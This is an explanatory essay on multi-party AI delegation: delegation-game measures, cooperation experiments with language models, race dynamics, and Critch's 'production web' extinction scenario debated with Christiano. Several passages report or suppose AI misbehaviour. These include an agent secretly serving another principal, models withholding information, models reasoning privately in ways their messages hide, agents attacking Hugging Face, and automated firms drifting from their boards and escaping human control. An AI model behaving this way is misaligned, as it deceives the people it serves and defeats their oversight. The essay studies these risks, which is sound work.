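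In an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium of the pricing game, each shop takes the other's price as given. If the grocer's price stays high, the baker gains by undercutting it, so two high prices are not a Nash equilibrium. In a program equilibrium, the grocer's program is fixed but its price is not, because the program responds to what the baker submits. Critch and Krueger stress that the players must also resist a different temptation, which is to replace the whole agent instead of changing one choice. This makes the concept useful for asking whether a machine will replace a person. The example also shows that programs able to read each other can form a cartel at the customers' expense, even if they have never dealt with each other before.

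Comparing code word for word is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. A program could instead simulate the other to predict what it will do, but if both try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Critch showed in 2019 that programs can avoid this loop if each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. An extension of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks circular.

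People don't have source code to submit, so Critch and Krueger propose a triple (H, P, Q). H is a human, P is a program that models how the human makes decisions, and Q is an AI system. The triple is a human-compatible equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- P and Q are in program equilibrium, so nobody gains by replacing either of them.
- The way P behaves with Q is an excellent prediction of how H behaves with Q.

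If both conditions hold, there is some assurance that the relationship between the person and the AI system is stable. A trivial case is a game that pays only players who can prove they are human. Critch and Krueger ask whether there are any nontrivial cases in which a person would be, for practical purposes, irreplaceable.

The assurance is only as good as the model of the person, and Q has to rely on that model too. If the model predicts each of the blogger's decisions correctly 95% of the time, independently, it will get twenty in a row right only 36% of the time. A system that stopped cooperating after the first wrong prediction would therefore probably stop within twenty decisions. A program that reaches equilibrium with Q may also have to be so unlike a human that it can't predict any person's decisions. And if researchers learn how to build stable relationships between programs, developers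 could use that knowledge to build networks of machines that work reliably with one another but badly with people.

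## Separating failures of control from failures of cooperation

When the baker's and the grocer's pricing systems undercut each other, the owners earn 4 between them out of a possible 6, even though each system pursues its own owner's profit. The owners could also lose money because one system was pursuing something else, or was bad at setting prices. The owners' accounts might look much the same in each case, but the fixes would be different. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a mathematical way to tell the cases apart.

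"Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games" describes a problem of control as an agent not acting according to its own principal's preferences, and a problem of cooperation as the agents not working well together. In ARCHES, by contrast, "control" means the ability to regain command of a system. Either problem can arise because the parties want different things (poor alignment) or because the agents are bad at getting what they want (poor capability).

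### Two payoffs for every outcome

In a delegation game, each principal has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a utility Uᵢ for principal i and a utility uᵢ for that principal's agent. In the pricing example, Uᵢ is what the owner earns. The agent's utility describes which outcomes its choices favor and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything.

The principals' welfare, W, is the average of their utilities, and w is the average of the agents' utilities. Sourbut and colleagues want to explain the principals' lost welfare, W_max − W, where W_max is the highest average utility the principals could get from any outcome. When both prices are low, the owners average 2 instead of 3, so the loss is 1.

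### Four measures

The same preferences can appear as different numbers. The baker values the four price combinations at 3, 1, 4 and 2, but would make the same choices with values of 30, 10, 40 and 20. Before comparing utilities, the researchers therefore subtract a constant, such as the average, and divide by the size, m, of the result. Subtracting the baker's average of 2.5 leaves 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. The size of this list is the square root of the sum of its squares, about 2.24. In the table, a tilde marks utilities after both steps, and m(a − b) is the distance between two sets of them.

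| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Value with two low prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | 1 − ½ m(Ũᵢ − ũᵢ) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's: 1 if identical, 0 if opposite | 1 for each agent |
| Individual capability (IC) | (result − worst) / (best − worst) | How much of what it could get for itself an agent does get, given what the others do | 1 for each agent |
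| Collective alignment (CA) | 1 − weighted average of m(μ − ũᵢ) | How close each agent's preferences are to the group's | 0.05 |
| Collective capability (CC) | (w − w_near) / (w_max − w_eq) | How much of the loss from selfish play the agents avoid | 0 |

In the formula for collective alignment, μ stands for the group's preferences. It is the sum of the agents' utilities, after subtracting each one's constant, divided by the sum of their sizes, m. Agents with stronger preferences have a larger m and so count for more. The pricing agents score only 0.05 because each one's favorite outcome is the other's least favorite, although both prefer two high prices to two low ones.

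For collective capability, w_eq is the agents' lowest average in any equilibrium and w_max is their highest average in any outcome. Agents that make mistakes may do worse than an equilibrium, so w_near is the lowest average in any near-equilibrium that agents of their individual capability could reach. The w in the formula is the lowest average the agents actually allow. Faithful, fully capable pricing agents score (2 − 2)/(3 − 2) = 0 if both price low and 1 if both price high. The measure is the same whether the agents cooperate through contracts, messages or threats.

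Successful cooperation can look like incompetence when individual capability is measured while agents interact. If both agents price high, each earns 3 but could have earned 4 by undercutting the other. Pricing high is therefore the worse of each agent's two options, and the formula gives it a score of 0. Measuring each agent's capability while it acts alone avoids this problem.

### The bound on lost welfare

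The main theorem limits how much welfare the principals can lose:

W_max − W ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w_eq − w_near) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w_eq)] + R

Here n is the number of principals, Mᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The factor r converts the agents' utilities into the principals' units. The parts of the bound correspond to different faults:

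- The sum over (1 − IAᵢ) covers agents that don't share their principals' preferences. It disappears if every agent is faithful.
- The difference w_eq − w_near covers individual mistakes, and disappears if every agent is fully capable.
- The part with (1 − CC) covers failures to cooperate.
- The remainder R covers agents whose joint decisions give their principals the wrong relative weights. It can be zero if the weights match or if all the agents have the same preferences.

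A separate bound depends on collective alignment (CA). Let w_ideal be the average if every agent could have its favorite outcome at once. Then w_ideal − w_max is at most (K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − CA). The same bound applies to the principals. Each owner has a favorite outcome worth 4 to them, but they can't both have their favorites, and the best average they can reach is 3. Better cooperation can't close that gap, because the owners want incompatible outcomes.

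For the two faithful agents that undercut each other, the cooperation part of the main bound is 1 and every other part is zero. The owners also lose exactly 1 on average.

### Making one agent unfaithful

Suppose the grocer's agent secretly tries to maximize the baker's earnings. It always prices high, because the baker earns more that way whatever her own agent does. The baker's agent prices low, so she earns 4 and the grocer earns 1. The table compares this with other arrangements and gives the owners' total earnings.

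| Whom the agents serve | Agents don't cooperate | Agents cooperate perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Each serves its own owner | 4 | 6 |
| Both serve the baker | 5 | 5 |
| Each serves the other owner | 6 | 6 |

One disloyal agent raises the owners' total from 4 to 5 if the agents don't cooperate, but lowers it from 6 to 5 if they do. The harm from a failure of control therefore depends on how well the agents cooperate. The grocer loses either way, since he would have earned 2 or 3 with a faithful agent.

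Sourbut and colleagues write that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. "Necessary" has to mean necessary for a guarantee, because faults can cancel out in a particular game, as when two disloyal agents give the owners the full 6 even without cooperating.

The bound is also much less informative here than it was for the faithful agents. With one disloyal agent, it allows an average loss of about 4.24, but the actual loss is 0.5, and no outcome in the pricing table could lose the owners more than 1.

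### Perfect scores that don't prevent bad outcomes

Owners can lose almost all the possible gains even when they have perfect control of their agents. In a version of the pricing example with different payoffs, each owner earns 99 if both price high and 1 if both price low. If only one undercuts, that owner earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Faithful, capable agents still undercut each other, so each owner gets 1 instead of 99.

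Making the agents' preferences more similar doesn't necessarily help either. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name an amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, except that the player who named less gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they want nearly the same thing. But each gains by naming slightly less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. As the range of amounts grows, collective alignment approaches 1 while the loss approaches the largest possible.

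Small mistakes can do just as much harm. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game where perfectly rational agents reach the ideal outcome, but nearly rational ones can end up close to the worst. In the bad outcome, each agent does almost as well as it can given the other's choice, but that choice leaves very little to gain.

Agents can also cooperate successfully by their own preferences and still produce a poor outcome for the people they serve. In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. Both cars favor the autobahn, though the first car's passenger prefers the beachfront. If both take the autobahn, congestion reduces the passengers' total payoff to 5 out of a possible 10. Cooperating cars would take different roads, and their own total payoff would be the same whichever car took the beachfront. The passengers' total, however, would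 be 10 if the first car took it and 6 if the second did.

Even agents that are faithful, capable and, in the technical sense, fully cooperative guarantee their principals only a Pareto-optimal outcome, which can be worse for some of them than no cooperation. Suppose the baker's agent counts every unit of her earnings three times. This doesn't change its preferences, so it is still perfectly aligned with her. But the agents' total is now 3 × 3 + 3 = 12 if both charge high prices and 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 if only the baker undercuts. If the agents cooperate to maximize that total, the grocer earns 1, less than the 2 he earns when nobody cooperates.

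### Random games and limited observations

To test the bounds, the researchers generated delegation games by drawing the principals' and agents' utilities at random and adjusting them until each game had the levels of alignment they wanted. They then found all the outcomes that agents of a given capability could reach, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. In the main experiment, they held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, using 25 games with about ten outcomes each for every value of the fourth.

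Principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser as games grew and as the other measures fell. In another 100,000 simulated games, mismatched weights reduced the principals' welfare even when the agents were aligned and cooperative.

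These simulations show how tight the bounds usually are. They are weaker evidence that the measures predict what real AI systems do, because the program set the agents' outcomes by applying the definitions of capability.

The researchers also estimated the measures from samples of 100 random games, with up to 10,000 outcomes per game. Alignment was far easier to estimate, because an observer can compare the agent's and principal's utilities in whatever outcomes occur. To estimate capability, the observer also has to know what the agents could have achieved instead. The proposed method assumes that utilities are never negative and that the observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. Even with these assumptions, it gives only upper limits. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest welfare observed divided by the highest. If an observer saw two low prices every morning,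 welfare would be 2 each time and the limit would be 2/2 = 1, a perfect score, even though the agents never cooperated.

Even the estimate of alignment requires data on the agents' utilities, and nobody can observe a language model's utilities directly. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) show in *Even More Deception* why watching the model's behavior may not be enough. They had language models play Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and changed one player's objective without changing its role. The altered players consistently reasoned differently in private, but their public messages showed little sign of it.

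### Language models that don't share

The closest follow-up with language models seems to be *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), which put ten copies of a model in a game where each task required four pieces of information that other copies might hold. Copies lost nothing by sharing, and every copy had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asked for information, answered requests and submitted tasks on time completed about 204 tasks.

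To separate cooperation from competence, the researchers had a program take over part of the exchange. When the program made all the requests, the models mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested that they were withholding information. When the program answered all the requests, the models only had to ask for the right information and submit finished tasks. The table shows results for five of the eight models, as a percentage of the simple program's score.

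| Model | No automation | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but didn't share reliably, while Gemini 2.5 Flash shared but did the rest of the work badly. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests without automation, but its score fell by two thirds when the program made the requests. Perhaps it handled a large number of requests badly, which would be a failure of competence.

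Small payments for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, and explicit instructions about what to do roughly doubled the scores of those that lacked competence. But a model that was trying to maximize group revenue wouldn't need a payment to share information. A model that withholds it is failing both to cooperate with the other copies and to pursue the goal in its instructions, so withholding is also a problem of control. Because all ten copies had the same goal, the experiment is a single/multi case and doesn't test agents that serve different people.

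Agents that serve different people can be too accommodating. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that training as a general assistant makes a model open, agreeable and eager for consensus, and that these habits let other parties exploit it when it negotiates for someone. An observer might credit such an agent with cooperating when it is failing its own principal.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) comes close to measuring collective capability. It tests 41 models in six games and places their behavior between a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto-optimal outcome. This method works best when a game has one obvious target. In the pricing game, three of the four outcomes are Pareto-optimal for the owners, so someone would have to choose one of them as the target.

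### Assumptions about goals, people and welfare

A delegation game treats each agent's goals as fixed, but a language model's apparent goals can change with its instructions and surroundings. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, including in a market where sellers choose how much to produce, but the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, recent models consistently chose the selfish option in social dilemmas played only once. A score for collective capability therefore describes particular agents in a particular situation, and may not carry over to other agents or situations.

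Principals also choose their agents and instructions, a choice the model leaves out. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write strategies for social dilemmas under either selfish or public-spirited instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever language model and kind of instruction had earned others more. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish agents and welfare was low. Better control wouldn't have prevented this, because the users themselves had switched to selfish instructions.

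A principal may even have a reason to mislead her own agent. Suppose a baker's agent has a rule against undercutting but will cut prices to clear stale bread. If undercutting is the baker's best move, she gains by claiming that her bread is stale. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves more generally that where an honest principal has a single best action, a safeguard that blocks it must either make the action unavailable under every instruction or leave her with a reason to lie. The paper proposes measuring the agent's misalignment by how much she could gain by lying.

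The alignment scores also depend on how distance is measured. For the two cars, the paper's worked example gives individual alignments of 0.33 and 0.83, using a simplified method chosen for convenient numbers. The method used in the experiments gives about 0.24 and 0.90. The second car scores as more faithful under both methods, but a rule requiring a score of at least 0.85 would reject it under the simplified method and approve it under the experimental one.

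As with the shared planner, we can't tell from people's choices how much weight each person should get in the principals' welfare. In the worked example, the second passenger's preferences are three times as strong as the first's only because the second's payoffs range more widely. Whether we add or multiply also matters here. If we multiply the owners' earnings, two low prices score 2 × 2 = 4 and the outcome with one disloyal agent scores 4 × 1 = 4, so disloyalty no longer appears to be an improvement.

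Customers have no utility function in the model, since they haven't delegated anything. If the pricing agents had perfect scores for control and collective capability, and weighed the owners' interests equally, they would keep both prices high at the customers' expense.

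## How one-to-one delegation becomes many-to-many

A delegation game has a fixed number of owners and agents, but in practice both numbers can grow. Suppose the baker and her nephew build the first AI planner in town that reliably does what they want, and their bread starts arriving well before anyone else's. Critch and Krueger describe four ways such an arrangement can gain people, systems or both.

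| Pathway | In the town | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders seek a share of control | The pharmacist offers to pay half the running costs if the planner also serves him | Multi/single |
| The creators disagree about its use | The nephew wants to rent the planner out, but the baker wants to keep it for bread | Multi/single |
| The creators sell copies | The grocer buys one | Multi/multi |
| Rivals replicate the capability | The florist sees what the planner can do and hires a programmer to build another | Multi/multi |

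The baker and her nephew counted as one stakeholder while they agreed. They may never have discussed renting the planner out, either because they didn't expect to succeed or because they didn't know what it would be able to do.

Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis generalizes from these pathways. They argue that soon after one party can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will probably exist for others to share control of the system, for its creators or other institutions to replicate it, or both. The thesis concerns only incentives, so the pharmacist may want a share of control over the planner and never get it.

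One objection is that the first system could be powerful enough to stop anyone from building a second. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this is logically valid but politically and socially "crazy", because a plan to take over the world and then save it would alienate the people whose help the planners would need. If ten laboratories had such a plan, he would also worry that one would wrongly think it was ready. These are good reasons not to aim for a single dominant system, but someone might still try.

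### Why good research can lead to a harmful release

Critch compares research on the single/single case to studying clay before building a house out of it. For example, if researchers learn how to make a pricing agent faithful to its owner, they can rule out disloyalty as the cause when two such agents start a price war. Critch and Krueger call this a research benefit, which they distinguish from the benefits of deployment.

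Once a pricing agent is faithful to its owner, its developer can sell it to every shop in town. The agents then affect one another and every shop's customers, although the developer designed them for one owner. The same breakthrough can therefore help researchers studying multi/multi delegation, but harm the public if developers release the agents before anyone has studied how they interact.

Critch thinks alignment research could hasten the shift to many-to-many delegation. A company can't easily sell a powerful system that won't do what its users want, so he expects a solution to the one-to-one problem to bring the technology quickly from the laboratory into the economy. Alignment researchers have long warned that powerful AI may arrive before anyone knows how to align it. Critch adds that even if they solve that problem in time, people may not yet know how to manage many parties and many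 systems.

Developers haven't waited for a full solution to alignment before releasing AI systems. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A product can sell well if it usually does what its users want. Holding back alignment research would therefore probably not prevent multi/multi delegation, though people might delegate more important tasks if alignment improved.

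Societies often release technologies too early and correct the mistakes afterward. Critch and Krueger point out that this doesn't work for a mistake that causes human extinction.

### Ozone, flash crashes and preparation

The urgency of the research depends partly on how well people would cope without it. An optimist would expect institutions to coordinate their use of powerful one-to-one systems by non-technical means, perhaps with help from the systems themselves. Critch and Krueger give two examples of past success. In 1973, scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFC production. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, has created and governed the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

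Neither example is much like a race between AI developers. Fourteen years is fast for a treaty, but AI systems can change a great deal in a single year. With internet standards, as with the rule that let two vans pass in a narrow lane, everyone gains by following the same rule as everyone else, so there is little temptation to break it.

A pessimist would expect people to struggle unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. On 6 May 2010, trading programs run by competing firms contributed to the flash crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices. AI systems that interact across much more of society could produce larger surprises. The other historical example is the First World War. Armies fought with machine guns and mustard gas but hadn't adapted their tactics to them, and unprecedented numbers of people died.

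Critch and Krueger also ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might improve enormously. But if the fastest-growing industries were heavy polluters, they could wreck the environment before anyone responded, and the upheaval could encourage people to seize power. Widespread access to powerful one-to-one AI might destabilize society in a similar way.

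These examples show that coordination can succeed or fail, but not how often each happens. In the flash crash, share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon, so it is better evidence that interacting programs can surprise their owners than that the damage will last.

Critch and Krueger make a value judgment that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They don't try to predict which view will prove right. They suggest that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcomes they expect. This precautionary view can hold even if disaster is unlikely, as long as it would be bad enough to justify preparing. It leaves open how many resources to devote to preparation, and how many of those to take from research on the single/single case.

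### Sharing control to slow a race

Developers have a reason to race if whoever finishes first decides how to use the technology. Suppose two equally capable laboratories are competing, and finishing first is worth 100 while finishing second is worth nothing. If one laboratory skimps on safety and the other doesn't, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. Each laboratory that skimps also adds a risk of accidents that lowers both laboratories' expected payoffs by 15.

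The table shows what one laboratory can expect in this case and in a second one. In the second, the two laboratories agree beforehand to share control, which makes finishing first worth 60 and finishing second worth 40.

| This laboratory's choice | Winner takes all, rival careful | Winner takes all, rival skimps | Shared control, rival careful | Shared control, rival skimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
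| Careful | 50 | 15 | 50 | 31 |
| Skimps | 55 | 20 | 39 | 20 |

If the winner takes all, skimping is better whatever the rival does, so both laboratories skimp and expect 20 each instead of 50. If they share control, being careful is better whatever the rival does. The shares don't have to be nearly equal for this to hold, because skimping raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which makes up for the loss of 15 only if finishing first is worth at least 75 more than finishing second.

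This reasoning leads Critch and Krueger to propose making powerful systems easier to share. Designers could build a system that accounts for several users' beliefs and values. Two institutes could also give each other some control over how each uses a new technology. The simplest technical version is a program that won't run until several people have entered their passwords.

Sharing control may also make a group more cautious than its members would be alone. In Critch's example, one committee member would accept some risk to the world for research on aging, and another would accept it for space travel. Neither wants to take that risk for the other's goal, but both want humanity to survive, so they may agree to wait until they can proceed more safely.

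A laboratory will be careful only if it expects the winner to keep the agreement, and a third laboratory that never signed may still race. Critch and Krueger warn of other problems. Companies that share control may collude against the public, which is one reason for antitrust law. Their operations may become so entangled that one company's failure causes the other to fail. Members of a joint committee may fall into groupthink, or each may assume that someone else is responsible for safety.

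### Copies and rivals

The multiplicity thesis is about AI systems powerful enough to attract this kind of competition. Today's systems may be less powerful than the ones Critch and Krueger had in mind, but they still offer a partial test, and they support the claim about replication well.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks. The count appears to be by model, so it may include companies overtaking themselves, and it doesn't show that the lead is open to many companies.

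Open-weight models are better evidence of how far a capability spreads. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Epoch scores it at about 152, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Such comparisons are rough, because Epoch's margin of error for that score runs from 148 to 159.

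The lag also depends on the skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer exercises. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, includes later results for hacking and a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

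| What the tests measured | Source and date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, testing GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking for earlier open-weight models, so its results suggest that the gap has narrowed. Epoch's figures for general capability don't show any narrowing. Even a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

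But a model that trails the leaders can still do damage. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself from OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

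Critch and Krueger describe another danger of spreading capabilities. One group might run a powerful system that lacks a crucial ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it. If the system found and used the algorithm, the combination could be prepotent even though neither group meant to build such a system. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks the most likely routes to extinction are mostly of this kind, with nobody clearly responsible. The evidence on open-weight models shows that strong capabilities become public within months, though it doesn't show that this scenario will happen.

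### Who controls the strongest systems

More users and more copies have clearly followed the first successful systems, though it is less certain whether more parties have gained real control. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users can instruct its models, but OpenAI's rules take priority over their instructions, and the company can change or withdraw a model. People who download an open-weight model control their copy, but it is usually months behind the best closed models.

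Developers have also kept some of the strongest capabilities for chosen partners. Anthropic let companies in its Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the model's public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model contributed. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

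Computing power is concentrated too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on data centers, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). A small company can download an open-weight model for free, but it can't run a million copies at once without renting or buying many chips.

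Disagreements among creators haven't always led to shared control either. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about the company's direction. Critch and Krueger expected such a split to produce several stakeholders with one system, but this one produced a second developer with its own systems. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was over who would run the company, and one company still controlled its models afterwards.

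Outsiders have gained some access to the leading developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

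In Critch and Krueger's terms, evaluators and auditors mainly add comprehension. They could make a race less dangerous by showing each company that its rivals aren't skimping on safety. But an auditor who can't stop a release doesn't share control of it, and companies that share information still have a reason to race if the winner keeps control.

An outsider who can veto a closed model might still have no say over the open-weight models that later match it. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risks, but The Next Web reported that the framework did not yet cover open-weight models.

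## Whether solving the one-to-one problem would be enough

If every shop owner in town had an AI system that reliably did what its owner wanted, the owners could ask their systems to warn them about traffic jams and negotiate a way out. If that worked, multi/multi delegation might need no technical research of its own, because good assistants would deal with its problems as they arose. Critch doubts this would be enough, and Christiano has argued against him at length.

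ARCHES deliberately does not rank its 29 research directions. Critch took a stronger position in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), where he scored ten existing fields on how much they help prevent human extinction or anything comparably bad. He gave preference learning, the study of how machines can learn what people want, 1 out of 10, and gave accountability, which he classes as multi/multi, 8. He wrote that about half his motivation for writing was a concern that progress on one-to-one alignment is not enough for human survival.

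Research areas that involve more people and systems don't always score higher. Research on machines that learn by trial and error in groups scores only 2, because companies will probably use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines, and machines that cooperate well might exclude people. Interpretability, which makes a system's reasoning easier to understand, counts as single/single but scores 8, partly because institutions may cooperate more easily if they can see how one another's systems work.

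Critch expects aligned systems to spread widely, as the multiplicity thesis predicts, and to make society too fast and complicated for people to follow. People would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. He calls it "a terrible idea" to leave the design of those algorithms to future AI, because people would be less able to check whether its answers were reasonable.

### The production web

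The 2020 post contained no concrete story of how humanity might die out. Critch published several on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main one is about what he calls the production web and begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning.

Competing software companies use the algorithm to build assistants for managers. The assistants are so good that managers let them run staff directly, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Eventually they can keep operating without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

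People get plenty of cheap goods. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Lawyers can't easily show that the companies are doing harm, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers benefit. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the companies' well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

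Critch then changes who does what, and in what order:

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1a | Managers automate their jobs first, and companies abandon slow banks |
| 1b | Engineers automate their jobs first, and management software comes later |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind |
| 1d | Automated organizations that trade in a new digital currency make deals with almost every major company within 150 days |

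All four versions end in extinction. Critch calls the pattern they share a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means the process tends to continue when something disturbs it, and "agent-agnostic" means it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

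In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more. If one company refuses to automate, it loses business to a company that does, so stopping or aligning a single company changes little. Critch recommends making sure that each system has a strong preference against human extinction, and also reducing the pressure, for example by finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers these remedies complementary. Some processes of this kind are useful, and he endorses a proposal for one in which private regulators would compete to find ways to control AI risks.

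One reader objected that the stories assume too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel against automation. This makes the process less robust than Critch suggests, although it may only delay the ending.

### What a faithful company would do with its wealth

Christiano asked why the shareholders in the story fare so badly. A company normally produces things to benefit its owners. An aligned company could automate everything and trade as fast as its rivals, and still hand over its wealth when the owners asked for it. If every machine in the company aims to benefit the owners, the story needs an explanation of how that aim disappears.

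Christiano also asked why a faithful automated chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to its board. If food and oxygen were running out, aligned machines should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. The story therefore looked to him like a failure of one-to-one alignment, repeated in many companies.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, an automated chief executive starts out meeting the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to agree on a way to stop together.

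Small risks also accumulate over many operations. Critch calculates that people must be 99.99994% sure that each operation will avoid a disaster to be even 55% sure that a million of them all will. If the risks were independent, a system that was safe in 99.99% of operations would almost certainly fail at least once in a million.

Christiano didn't accept that such a chief executive was aligned. He considered it a standard case of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. A system isn't faithful if its owners can keep their property only by checking on it so often that it can't do its job.

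The two men disagree partly about a word, but a harder case remains. Suppose each of ten companies gains 2 by cutting its board meetings, but each company that does so makes all ten, itself included, lose 1. Cutting meetings leaves a company 1 better off whatever the others do, but if all ten cut them, each ends up with 2 − 10 = −8. A completely honest AI chief executive could predict this and would still have to tell its board that the company would end up with −9 if it alone kept its meetings, so making the AI more faithful wouldn't help.

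### Whether concern for people is a handicap

Critch expects companies that care only about growth to outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thinks caring about people is too small a handicap to matter. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, but one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, her share falls by only about 31%.

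This calculation assumes that nobody takes her property by force. Christiano thought that competition was more likely to do harm through war or insecure property rights, and that it would be more useful to discuss the treaties that people and their aligned machines would try to arrange.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could be a large advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them begins to put efficiency first, but the change is too subtle to prompt negotiations. That culture pulls ahead, and the other copies it to keep up. The efficiency-minded groups in both cultures then cooperate easily, because production is a simpler goal to agree on than human flourishing.

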